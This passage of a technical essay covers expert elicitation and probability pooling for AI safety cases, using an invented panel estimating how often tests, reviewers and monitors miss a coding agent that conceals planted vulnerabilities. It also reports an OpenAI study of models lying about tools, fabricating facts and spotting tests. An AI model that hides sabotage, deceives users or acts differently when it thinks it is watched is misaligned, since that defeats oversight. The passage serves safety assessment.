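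In every format, the facilitator should avoid suggesting a number. In a larger experiment, with about 90 people in each group, participants estimated the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims and the probability that they had more than 2 million. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both. For the same reason, "Would the reviewer accept more than half of them?" would be a poor opening question. No format does much to reduce availability bias, because it affects the evidence that experts remember before they choose a number.

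### Sharing reasons and recording dissent

Once everyone has answered privately, the facilitator shows the panel all the answers and asks what could make the true rate higher or lower. In the invented session, Chen's median for the review stage is 75%, far above the others. Chen reminds the panel that most of the missed agents will be good at concealment. Ada, Dora and Emil realise that they had been picturing an average agent with the property and raise their estimates. Bram does not raise his, because he thinks that most misses come from gaps in the tests and that a reviewer who reads the agent's code would notice the vulnerabilities.

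| Expert | First median | Final median | Final quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 40% | 30% and 50% |
| Bram | 25% | 25% | 18% and 33% |
| Chen | 75% | 70% | 60% and 79% |
| Dora | 35% | 45% | 34% and 56% |
| Emil | 40% | 50% | 38% and 62% |

The discussion cleared up a misunderstanding and uncovered a real disagreement about why tests miss dangerous agents. The written record should keep both explanations and all five final answers, because a later study of missed agents could show whether Bram or Chen is right. SHELF has templates for such a record, which include what people said but not who said it, so that experts can disagree with a colleague or a client without being named.

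The facilitator can also check whether each expert's answers make sense together. Ada's final median for the test stage is 20%, with quartiles of 12% and 30%, and her median for the use stage is 10%, with quartiles of 5% and 18%. If her medians are right, then out of 1,000 agents with the property, 200 would get past the tests, the reviewer would accept 80 of those, and 8 of those would cause harm within the year. If she finds 8 implausible, she should revisit her answer for at least one stage. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) describe a similar check used in planning a medical trial, in which they showed each doctor a sample of 100 patients that matched the doctor's own answers.

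### Delphi, SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

The invented session borrows from several protocols. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares them for healthcare decisions. The panel sizes below come from *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* and, for IDEA, from Hemming and colleagues.

| Protocol | Usual panel | Contact between experts | Final answer |
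|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 4 to 8 works well, larger panels possible | Anonymous summaries between rounds | Convergence, or an average after a fixed number of rounds |
| SHELF | 4 to 8 | Discussion led by a facilitator | One distribution agreed by the group |
| IDEA | 10 to 20 | Discussion between two private rounds | An average of the second answers |
| Cooke's classical model | 4 to 8 works well, larger panels possible | None needed | An average weighted by performance on test questions |

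IDEA uses a larger panel partly for practical reasons. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that groups improve only slightly as they grow beyond 6 to 12 members.

Delphi's anonymity protects junior experts. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation*, a 2015 review, describes the reduced social pressure as a major strength compared with other group methods. But converging answers are not necessarily accurate, since people may simply move towards the majority. Delphi researchers also have no settled definition of consensus, and have accepted anything from 51% to 80% agreement. In the invented session, a Delphi summary would have shown Ada, Dora and Emil that one colleague had answered 75%, but without Chen's reasons they might have dismissed that answer as an outlier.

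Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding one discussion to a standard Delphi process makes the answers more accurate. In their worked example, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one member answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was high enough to bring the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, close to the true value of 0.14. One question cannot establish how accurate IDEA is in general, but the example shows that a single answer can distort a small group's average and that a short discussion can correct it.

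SHELF goes further and has the group agree on one distribution. If the experts still disagree, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. A single distribution helps when a decision-maker needs one answer, but groups that seek agreement can become overconfident. Soares and colleagues warn that consensus methods may be less suitable when the aim is to find where further evidence is needed. For the review stage, an agreed figure of 45% would hide that Bram and Chen have different theories of how tests fail. Separate final answers, as in IDEA, would serve this panel better.

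Williams and colleagues tested SHELF and Cooke's model on the same experts. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten questions whose answers the organisers already knew, first on their own and then as a SHELF group. The analysts also combined the individual answers, once with equal weights and once with Cooke's weights, which they calculated for each question from the other nine. They scored the results by the squared error of the median and by two measures that reward assigning high probability to the true answer.

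| Measure | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Equal weights | Cooke's weights | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (lower is better) | 2,939.8 | 26.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 | 14.7 | 18.8 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 48.5 | 45.9 | 40.2 | 37.3 | 36.3 | 34.9 |
| Quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Cooke's weights gave the most accurate medians, and SHELF did best on the other two measures. Even equal weights beat every individual expert on those two measures, although Expert 3 had a slightly smaller squared error. Three experts and ten questions are too few to rank the protocols, and the SHELF group had the advantage of seeing the questions twice. The SHELF distributions were also the narrowest, which could reflect shared knowledge or overconfidence.

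Larger comparisons cover only Cooke's weights and equal weights. Williams and colleagues report one, across 48 datasets, in which the error was 3% higher with equal weights than with Cooke's. They also report an earlier study in which Cooke's weights gave narrower distributions that were less well calibrated. These comparisons mostly test the weights on additional questions with known answers, because the quantities the experts met to estimate usually stay unknown. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* concludes that nobody can yet say which of the leading protocols is most accurate. A proper trial would have to assign many genuine experts to protocols at random and repeat this for many quantities.

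### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Cooke's model relies on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that each expert gets a calibration score and an information score, which together determine the expert's weight in the average.

The calibration score measures whether the truth falls in an expert's intervals as often as it should. Suppose an expert gives quartiles for 20 seed questions. About five true answers should fall in each of the four intervals that the quartiles create. Let q be the number of questions, s the share of answers that fall in an interval and p the share that should, here 0.25. The analyst calculates

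2q × Σ s ln(s/p),

where the sum runs over the four intervals. The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, taken from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert with five answers in each interval scores 1. One with eight below the lower quartile, two in each of the middle intervals and eight above the upper quartile scores about 0.05, because the middle intervals were much too narrow.

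The information score measures precision by how far an expert's intervals differ from an even spread over the question's whole range, which has to cover every expert's answers. The score for one question is Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability assigned to an interval and r is the share of the range inside it. On a scale from 0 to 100%, quartiles of 25%, 50% and 75% score 0, while quartiles of 10%, 20% and 30% score about 0.43. An expert could get a high information score by being precise and wrong, so Cooke multiplies it by the calibration score and can exclude anyone whose calibration is too poor. The motor neurone disease study excluded Expert 1 for this reason.

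Short tests cannot measure calibration well. If the overconfident expert had answered only ten questions in the same proportions, with four, one, one and four answers in the intervals, the score would have been 0.28 instead of 0.05. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation that organisers would need 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration, which is more than a panel of five busy people will provide. Ten or twenty seed questions may reveal severe overconfidence, but they are too few to rank the experts finely.

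*Design of the experiments*, a supplement to a British health-research report, also points out that scores on general-knowledge questions do not distinguish false beliefs from reasonable beliefs expressed badly. In either case, the truth can fall outside the range someone gives. Training could help people express their beliefs better but would do little to correct false ones.

### Possible seed questions for safety cases

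Williams and colleagues cite advice that seed questions should come from the experts' own field, and that questions about future events are better than questions about past ones. Benchmarks for AI agents can supply many such questions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of language models as simulated experts, uses the success rates of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks as known answers. One benchmark provides results for 20 agents on 40 professional-level tasks. A facilitator could ask human experts to predict a new agent's results before its developer publishes them. These questions would test how well experts judge what an agent can do, which is a different skill from judging how a safety case fails.

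A closer match would require experiments. For the test stage, the developer could train 50 practice agents to insert vulnerabilities, run its usual tests and ask the panel how many of the agents passed. For the review stage, a regulator could plant flaws in practice cases and ask how many of those cases the reviewers accepted. For the use stage, security staff could submit harmful code to the monitoring system and ask what share it caught. Nobody outside the organising team should know the results until the experts have answered.

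All of these exercises leave out the failures that people worry about most. The developer knows how to build only certain kinds of dangerous agent, and an agent that learned during ordinary training to conceal its behaviour may differ from one deliberately trained to conceal it. Good performance on seed questions would show that an expert understands the tests' known weaknesses, but would be weaker evidence that the expert can judge unknown ones. Soares and colleagues also point out that performance weights may increase the influence of experts who are well informed but biased. A developer's employee who has read every test report could score highly on questions about those tests and still be too optimistic about the release.

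### Whether to ask about stages or the total

The facilitator asks about each stage separately instead of asking directly how likely an agent with the dangerous property is to cause harm within the year. SaferAI's researchers prefer narrow questions because experts in their workshops said these were easier to reason about, and because the researchers found it easier to make sure that everyone was considering the same scenario. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from. If most of it comes from the review stage, the developer knows to improve the review.

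For evidence that people judge better when they divide a quantity into parts, SaferAI relies on the textbook *Uncertain Judgements*, which cites three works published between 1988 and 1996. None of them concerns AI, and SaferAI acknowledges that they are old and may not apply to its own kind of model.

A critic of SaferAI's approach replied that the errors return when the analyst puts the parts back together. If the experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and the analyst's formula hides this. The critic also doubted that a fixed chain could represent how people react. If a type of cyberattack proves profitable, more criminals will try it, and defenders will spend more to stop it. Experts who estimate the total can at least account for such reactions. In the coding-agent example, the first public case of a hidden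 vulnerability might lead every customer to tighten its checks, which would change the use-stage probability halfway through the year.

Small errors in the same direction also compound. If a panel puts the probability of each of three stages 20% too low, the product is only 51% of the correct figure. The estimate for the eight-phase attack chain of Anterola and colleagues was one-seventh of the simulated result, and an average shortfall of 22% per phase would be enough to produce that gap.

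A panel can use each method to check the other. SaferAI hopes to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct one to find unrealistic parts of its models, but has not yet had the time or the money to pay enough experts. A small panel would need to ask each expert only one more question, for the total. If Ada's stage estimates imply 8 harmful agents in 1,000 and her direct answer is 50, the facilitator should ask what she had in mind that the stages leave out. She may have thought of a route to harm that avoids the review. The stage estimates are clearly more useful for deciding where to improve the safeguards, but the evidence does not yet favour either method for estimating the total.

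### Human panels on AI risk and on safety cases

No published panel of human experts appears to have estimated stage-by-stage failure rates for a real developer's safety case. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a broader Delphi study, in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, at 10% or more over the next five years if AI development continued as usual. Even with "pragmatic mitigations", the chance stayed above 5% for all 24. These estimates concern the world as a whole, so a developer cannot derive from them how often its tests or reviewers fail. SaferAI's nine experts answered narrower questions, but about attackers' chances of success.

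The gap may exist partly because people seldom expect a safety case to contain such estimates. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write that safety cases do not aim to estimate how likely or severe a risk is, and they want separate risk models to supply those figures. But RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000 shows that a safety case can still depend on a probability. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case recommended that developers state their confidence in the top-level claim. They did not estimate that confidence themselves, because they thought an estimate would have little value until the developer had repaired the argument.

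## Fitting a beta distribution to an expert's answers

Each expert on the panel gives only a few numbers per stage, but the later calculations need a probability for every possible failure rate. An analyst fills the gaps by fitting a distribution to the answers. For a rate that must lie between 0 and 1, the usual choice is the beta distribution. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density at a failure rate p is

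p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Three formulas summarise it:

- the mean is a / (a + b);
- the variance is ab / ((a + b)² × (a + b + 1));
- the mode, or single most likely value, is (a − 1) / (a + b − 2) when a and b are both above 1.

The mean is also the probability the expert should give to a failure in the next case.

### Shapes for rare failures

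Raising a moves the distribution towards 1, raising b moves it towards 0, and raising both makes it narrower. Beta(1, 1) is flat. If both parameters are above 1, the density has a single hump. If a is 1 or less and b is above 1, the density is highest at zero, which suits an expert who thinks that a safeguard may never fail. These three distributions all have a mean of 1%:

| Distribution | Median | Chance that the rate is above 5% |
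|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 990) | 0.97% | practically zero |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.70% | 0.6% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.006% | 6.0% |

The first would suit an expert who can draw on a long record. The last would suit an expert who thinks the safeguard almost certainly works but could have a serious flaw.

A beta distribution suits a failure rate better than a normal distribution because it gives no probability to values below zero. A normal distribution with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 5% gives a 16% chance that the failure rate is negative. *Quantitative Toolchain Assurance* (2023), which uses beta distributions in an assurance case for software tools, points out that an analyst can also easily update one with new evidence by changing its two parameters.

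### From a mean and a standard deviation

On the invented panel, Dora uses the roulette format to answer the question about the test stage. She has 16 counters to show how often she thinks the tests would miss an agent that has the dangerous property.

| Share of dangerous agents missed | 0–10% | 10–20% | 20–30% | 30–40% | 40–50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora's counters | 2 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

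If the analyst places each counter at the middle of its bin, the mean m is 0.20 and the standard deviation s is 0.10. To find the matching beta distribution, let k = a + b. The formula for the mean then gives a = mk and b = (1 − m)k. Putting these into the formula for the variance gives s² = m(1 − m) / (k + 1), so

k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1.

For Dora, k = 0.16/0.01 − 1 = 15, so a = 3 and b = 12. Beta(3, 12) has a mode of 15.4%, a median of 18.6% and a mean of 20%. It gives a 90% chance that the rate lies between about 6% and 38.5%. The method works only if s² is smaller than m(1 − m). With a mean of 20%, for example, the standard deviation has to be below 40%.

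### From quartiles, or from a most likely value and a range

Ada gave a median of 20% for the same stage, with quartiles of 12% and 30%. The analyst looks for a beta distribution that puts probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 below 12%, 20% and 30% respectively. A beta distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't meet all three conditions exactly, and the analyst accepts the closest fit. R Documentation's *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities* explains that the SHELF software uses least squares, choosing the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the expert's cumulative probabilities and the fitted ones.

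The best fit for Ada is close to Beta(2, 7), which puts probabilities of 0.248, 0.497 and 0.745 below her three values. Its mean is 22%, higher than her median, because the distribution has a long upper tail. An analyst who used her median as the mean would understate the chance that the tests miss the next dangerous agent.

The software also requires a lower and an upper limit to fit a beta distribution, and *Getting Started with SHELF* notes that the software scales the distribution to run between them. For a failure rate, these limits should be 0 and 1. If the analyst entered the ends of the expert's plausible range instead, the fitted distribution would give zero probability to every rate outside that range, though the expert had said only that such a rate would be very surprising.

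Some protocols, such as the one in SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask for a most likely value and a range. If the most likely value (the mode) is c, the analyst can set a = 1 + c(k − 2) and b = 1 + (1 − c)(k − 2), then adjust k until the range contains the probability the expert assigned to it. For an expert who gives a mode of 15% and is 90% sure that the rate lies between 6% and 39%, k is about 15, which gives almost exactly Dora's distribution.

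PERT, a method from project planning, is simpler but makes stronger assumptions. It takes a minimum L, a mode M and a maximum U, and uses a beta distribution stretched between L and U with

a = 1 + 4(M − L)/(U − L) and b = 1 + 4(U − M)/(U − L).

A PERT distribution with a minimum of 5%, a mode of 15% and a maximum of 45% has a = 2, b = 4 and a mean of 18.3%. But a and b always add up to 6 in PERT, so the expert can express more or less confidence only by moving the ends of the range. PERT also rules out any rate above 45%, which is reasonable if the expert meant a true maximum, but not if they meant a value with a 5% chance of being exceeded.

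### When three answers fit no beta distribution

Suppose Emil's median for the use stage is 10%, with quartiles of 8% and 40%. He has put a quarter of his probability between 8% and 10%, and another quarter between 10% and 40%. Even the best-fitting beta distribution is about 10 percentage points off at both the lower quartile and the median.

The analyst should first ask Emil whether he made a mistake. If he didn't, he may have two situations in mind. Customers' code checks might catch nearly every hidden vulnerability, but they might miss most of them if the agent has learned what the checks look for. The analyst can then ask for the probability of each situation and a distribution of the failure rate in each, and combine the distributions, weighted by those probabilities. The result can have two humps between 0 and 1, which a single beta distribution cannot. The same approach would suit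 Ben, the expert who thought a developer's failure rate was either zero or 50%.

A closer fit to three answers is weak evidence for any type of distribution, so it does little to justify letting the software replace the beta with another type. *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities* warns that with only three judgements the skew-normal distribution is likely to fit best, because it has three parameters. The skew-normal can also give probability to failure rates below zero.

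### Checking the fit with the expert

Even a closely fitted distribution implies probabilities that the expert never gave. According to *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework* (2024), the SHELF software can report probabilities and percentiles from the fitted distribution for the expert to judge. The analyst might tell Dora that her distribution gives a 5% chance that the tests miss more than 38.5% of dangerous agents, and ask whether that sounds right. If it doesn't, the analyst should change the distribution, even if it fits her counters well.

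Dora may find it easier to judge a prediction about something she could observe. Suppose the developer trained 20 practice agents to insert vulnerabilities and ran its tests on all of them. Under Beta(3, 12), the tests would have only about a 6% chance of catching all 20. If Dora would expect a perfect result about half the time, either the distribution is too pessimistic or she thinks practice agents are easier to catch than real ones. The analyst needs to know which before using results from this kind of experiment.

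### Triangular and logit-normal distributions

The beta distribution is a convenient choice, but other distributions can match the same answers. A triangular distribution rises in a straight line to its mode and then falls in a straight line to its maximum. A logit-normal distribution assumes that the log-odds of failure, ln(p/(1 − p)), follow a normal distribution. Here are all three with Dora's mean of 20% and standard deviation of 10%, with the triangular distribution starting at zero:

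| Distribution | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Chance that the rate is above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 38.3% | 43.3% | 0 |
| Beta(3, 12) | 38.5% | 47.8% | 0.6% |
| Logit-normal | 39.2% | 50% | 1.0% |

The distributions barely differ at the 95th percentile, so a decision based on that figure would be much the same with any of them. But the triangular distribution gives zero probability to a rate above 47.3%, while the logit-normal gives a rate above 50% a higher probability than the beta does. The hard maximum is the triangular distribution's main weakness for a safety case, because a reviewer should worry about the possibility that a stage fails most of the time.

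The expert's quartiles don't determine the shape of the upper tail, because a quarter of the probability lies above the upper quartile and the expert has not said how it is spread. If a decision depends on very high failure rates, the facilitator should ask the expert about them directly, and the analyst should repeat the calculation with another type of distribution.

### Adding test results

Suppose the developer runs the experiment and the tests catch all 20 practice agents. By Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the density of Dora's distribution by the probability of the result. For f failures in n independent trials, that probability is proportional to p^f × (1 − p)^(n − f). The product is another beta density, with parameters a + f and b + n − f. With f = 0 and n = 20, Beta(3, 12) becomes Beta(3, 32), and the mean falls from 20% to 3/35, or 8.6%. The new 90% range is about 2.4% to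 17.4%.

Under this rule, a + b can be read as a number of observations. Dora's distribution has the same effect as 15 earlier trials in which the tests missed three agents. But the 15 measures only how sure she feels after reading some reports and thinking about them, not trials she has watched. An expert's overconfidence can therefore make the estimate respond too little to real evidence. If Dora had felt much surer and her answers had led to Beta(30, 120), with the same mean of 20%, the 20 clean trials would have lowered the mean only to 17.6%.

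An analyst could leave out Dora's answers and start from a neutral distribution, but with so little data, the choice of neutral distribution also affects the result. After 20 clean trials, the flat Beta(1, 1) gives a mean of 4.5%, while Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common alternative known as the Jeffreys prior, gives 2.4%.

Even a large number of real observations may deserve less weight than their count implies. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tested a vision system that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones. They turned these counts into a beta distribution, then widened it because they might not know enough about the quality of the test data. The developer of the coding agent could similarly count each practice agent as half a trial. Dora's distribution would then become Beta(3, 22), with a mean of 12%. This weight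 is a judgment, which the experts should make before they see the results.

Herd and Heinemann also depart from Bayes' rule once their system is in operation. Under that rule, one failure after a long clean record hardly changes the mean. They wanted a violation to reduce confidence at once, so they added a penalty. This makes sense for an alarm, but the resulting figure depends on how the designers set the penalty and is no longer the probability Bayes' rule would give.

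### Whether the trials resemble real use

The updating rule assumes that the failure rate is the same in the trials as in real use. If the practice agents were easier to catch than real ones, the new mean of 8.6% would be too low. We cannot tell from the 20 results alone whether they were easier to catch.

OpenAI has tested a similar assumption on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the model's last reply and had a new model write another. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and, after the new model's release, in real conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and froze revised forecasts after release, one day before anyone on the team looked at the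 outcomes. The table shows four of the 20 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, which is fairly good. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more useful where behaviour had changed. Of the 11 rates that moved by a factor of at least 1.5,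 the simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for eight.

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Suppose it had come from about three cases in 200,000 simulated replies. An analyst who started from the Jeffreys prior and treated those replies as ordinary trials would have been 95% sure that the true rate was below about 3.5 per 100,000, when it was ten times that. Simulating more replies would only have made the analyst more confident in the wrong rate.

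Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked for the cause of the errors by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. Since the model and the type of conversation were the same, any large gap had to come from the simulated environment. Differences between the simulated and real environments explained most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The developer of the coding agent could run a similar check by running the tests on an agent it has already deployed and comparing the results with that agent's record.

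Simulation made the trials harder to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conventional test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For failures this rare, the fitted distribution would still depend mostly on the expert's answers or the neutral starting point.

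### Counting doubts as observations

Researchers applied beta distributions to safety cases before the recent work on AI. In *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*, Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2016) proposed deriving one from the reviewers' list of doubts, or defeaters. In their method, a is the number of doubts the reviewers have resolved and b is the number that remain. The distribution describes confidence in a claim, so a high value is good. Resolving eight of ten doubts gives the same mean as resolving four of five, but a narrower distribution.

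Duan and colleagues use the example of an X-ray scanner that must not give anyone too much radiation. Reviewers have resolved 11 of 13 doubts about its software and 5 of 17 about a separate safety timer. Adding the counts gives Beta(16, 14), which has a mean of 53%. But both safeguards would have to fail for anyone to get too much radiation, so Duan and colleagues argue that the stronger one is enough. For the whole case, they use Beta(11, 2), which has a mean of 85%.

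The method treats doubts as if they were trials, which is hard to justify. The 20 observations added in Dora's case were real tests, but a reviewer who splits one resolved doubt into five raises the confidence without learning anything. If the reviewers resolve 99 trivial doubts and leave one fatal doubt open, the mean is 99%. Duan and colleagues let reviewers give important evidence up to four times the weight of unimportant evidence, but that is not enough to correct this case. An unresolved doubt also counts as evidence against the claim, although it may only mean that nobody has checked.

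NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 ways of quantifying confidence in safety arguments in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found counterexamples to nine, including an earlier version of Duan and colleagues' method in which analysts stated directly how much they believed, disbelieved or were unsure about each piece of evidence, instead of counting doubts. Most of the proposals relied on an illustrative example with a plausible answer, which shows little about how a method performs in general. Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone used a confidence figure to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

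The research institute fortiss later built the doubt-counting method into its AutoFOCUS software and described the work in *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, but methods of this kind have not become common. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) attribute this partly to subjectivity and to doubts about what the numbers mean and whether they deserve trust. Their alternative lets reviewers use vague but familiar words to express their confidence, and represents those words as fuzzy sets.

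## Combining a few experts, and the errors of small panels

After fitting, the analyst has a separate distribution from each expert for each stage. A decision-maker usually wants one figure, and with a small panel that figure depends heavily on how the analyst combines the answers. Suppose the five members of a second invented panel put the chance that a certain stage fails at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 15.6%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 7.2%. A regulator that refused anything above 10% would refuse on the mean but not on either of the other two figures.

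### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The mean treats each expert as equally likely to be right. If one of the five has the true rate and nobody can tell which, the chance of a failure in the next case is exactly 15.6%. The answer of 50% contributes 10 of those 15.6 percentage points. Giving one answer this much influence is reasonable if the expert may have noticed a flaw that the others missed, but not if the expert misread the question. Differences among low answers barely change the mean. If the lowest answer were 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean would fall only to 15.4%.

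The mean has the advantage of keeping parts and totals consistent. Suppose two experts agree that a stage has a 10% chance of failing. One expert attributes 1% to software bugs and 9% to deception by the agent, and the other attributes 9% to bugs and 1% to deception. The mean for each cause is 5%, and the two add up to 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.1% for each cause and 6.1% in total, even though both experts put the total at 10%.

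The median depends only on the order of the answers, so one extreme answer has little effect. It would still be 5% if the highest answer were 21% or 99%. The median works well in large groups. In a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions), taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* In a panel of five, however, the median is one person's answer. It also doesn't reflect what only a minority knows. If two members had found a fatal flaw and answered 90%, the median would not move until a third agreed with them.

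To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. The result here is 0.077, which converts back to a probability of 7.2%. This rule suits experts whose odds are as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. It also gives the same result whether the analyst updates the odds before or after pooling them, provided the new evidence changes every expert's odds by the same factor. For example, if the evidence halves everyone's odds of failure, the geometric mean gives 3.7% in either order. The mean of the probabilities gives 9.7% if the analyst updates first and 8.5% if the analyst pools first.

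The geometric mean is vulnerable to very low answers. Changing the lowest answer to 0.01% reduces the pooled figure from 7.2% to 3.0%. An answer of zero would reduce it to zero, whatever the other four experts answered. Because one overconfident expert could remove a risk from the estimate, there is good reason to prefer the arithmetic mean for a safety case. The facilitator should still ask about the highest answer before relying on the arithmetic mean.

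### Pooling whole distributions

The three rules combine single numbers and leave out how sure each expert is. Suppose each of the five experts is as sure as someone who has watched 20 trials. Their distributions then range from Beta(0.2, 19.8), with a mean of 1%, to Beta(10, 10), with a mean of 50%.

An equal-weight mixture, also called a linear pool, averages the five densities. Drawing a value from it amounts to choosing an expert at random and then drawing a rate from that expert's distribution. Logarithmic pooling raises each density to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool of beta distributions is also a beta distribution, and its parameters are the averages of theirs. For these five experts, it is Beta(3.12, 16.88).

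| | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate is above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mixture | 15.6% | 19.7 points | 22% |
| Logarithmic pool | 15.6% | 7.9 points | about 5% |

The means match because all five experts are equally sure, but the pools handle disagreement very differently. The logarithmic pool concentrates probability on rates that no expert rules out. It puts about three-quarters of its probability below 20%, although the expert who answered 50% sees only a 0.2% chance that the rate is that low. This is defensible if the experts made random errors around a common answer. If they hold different theories of how the stage fails, a compromise may match none of the theories, and the mixture is the safer choice.

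Differences between the experts account for 88% of the variance in this mixture. Real panels may disagree less sharply. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from disagreement between the experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A pool that dropped the disagreement would still lose roughly half of that variation.

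Some analysts average the experts' quartiles instead, which can hide disagreement. In the panel on the invented coding agent, the final quartiles for the review stage average 36% and 56%, while a mixture of the five fitted distributions has quartiles of roughly 30% and 61%. The averaged quartiles describe how unsure a typical member is. They would stay the same if Bram's whole range moved down by ten points and Chen's moved up by ten.

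A mixture of the experts' distributions would tend to be too wide if the experts were all well calibrated and had different information. But experts are usually overconfident, and the extra width partly makes up for that.

### Weights learned from a few test questions

An analyst can also give more weight to experts who did better on seed questions, as in Cooke's classical model. The model has shown only a small advantage over equal weights, but it has a long record in other fields. Cooke and Goossens describe a database at the Delft University of Technology with 67,001 judgments by 521 experts. About three-quarters of the judgments concern volcanoes, dams and nuclear installations. No comparable collection exists for AI safety cases.

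Luck affects the weights even when the experts are equally good. The calibration score is defined so that a perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts give equally precise answers and their scores are independent, there is a 50% chance that one will get at least twice the weight of the other. More seed questions would not change this, but they would help identify badly calibrated experts by pushing their scores towards zero.

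On the panel of five, doubling the weight of the expert who answered 50% raises the mean from 15.6% to 21.3%, and halving that weight lowers the mean to 11.8%. A short test could produce either weight by chance.

The 2022 tournament also gives reason to doubt that accuracy on one kind of question carries over to another. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on 38 short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. All the correlations were close to zero, so the scores gave little guidance about whose risk estimates to trust. Closely matched seed questions might do better, because an experiment on a safeguard is much more similar to that safeguard's failure rate than the short-term questions were to risks up to 2100. But with ten or so loosely matched questions, weighting experts equally is easier to defend.

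### Treating opinions as observations

When the developer of the coding agent tested 20 practice agents, the analyst could add the results to the parameters of Dora's Beta(3, 12). Adding several experts' parameters together in the same way narrows the range without any new test results to justify it. Suppose five experts all have Beta(3, 12) for the test stage. Adding their parameters gives Beta(15, 60). The mean is still 20%, but the 90% range shrinks from about 6%–38.5% to about 13%–28%, and the chance that the tests miss more than 30% of dangerous agents falls from 16% to about 2%.

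These experts all read the same briefing pack, so adding their parameters counts its evidence five times. Addition would be right if each expert had watched 15 separate trials. If they have no information beyond the pack, the combined distribution should still be Beta(3, 12), which both the mixture and the logarithmic pool give.

Experts on most panels share some but not all of their information. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines how a decision-maker should combine their judgments, including when the data are a series of successes and failures. Suppose five experts all saw the same ten trials, with two misses, and each also saw five trials that no one else did, with one miss. Counting the shared trials once gives 35 trials and seven misses. The combined distribution is then Beta(7, 28), with a 90% range of about 10%–32%. Experts can seldom divide their knowledge this way, because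 most of it comes from reading and experience rather than countable trials. An analyst who can't establish the overlap should not narrow the distribution merely because several people agree.

### The effective number of experts

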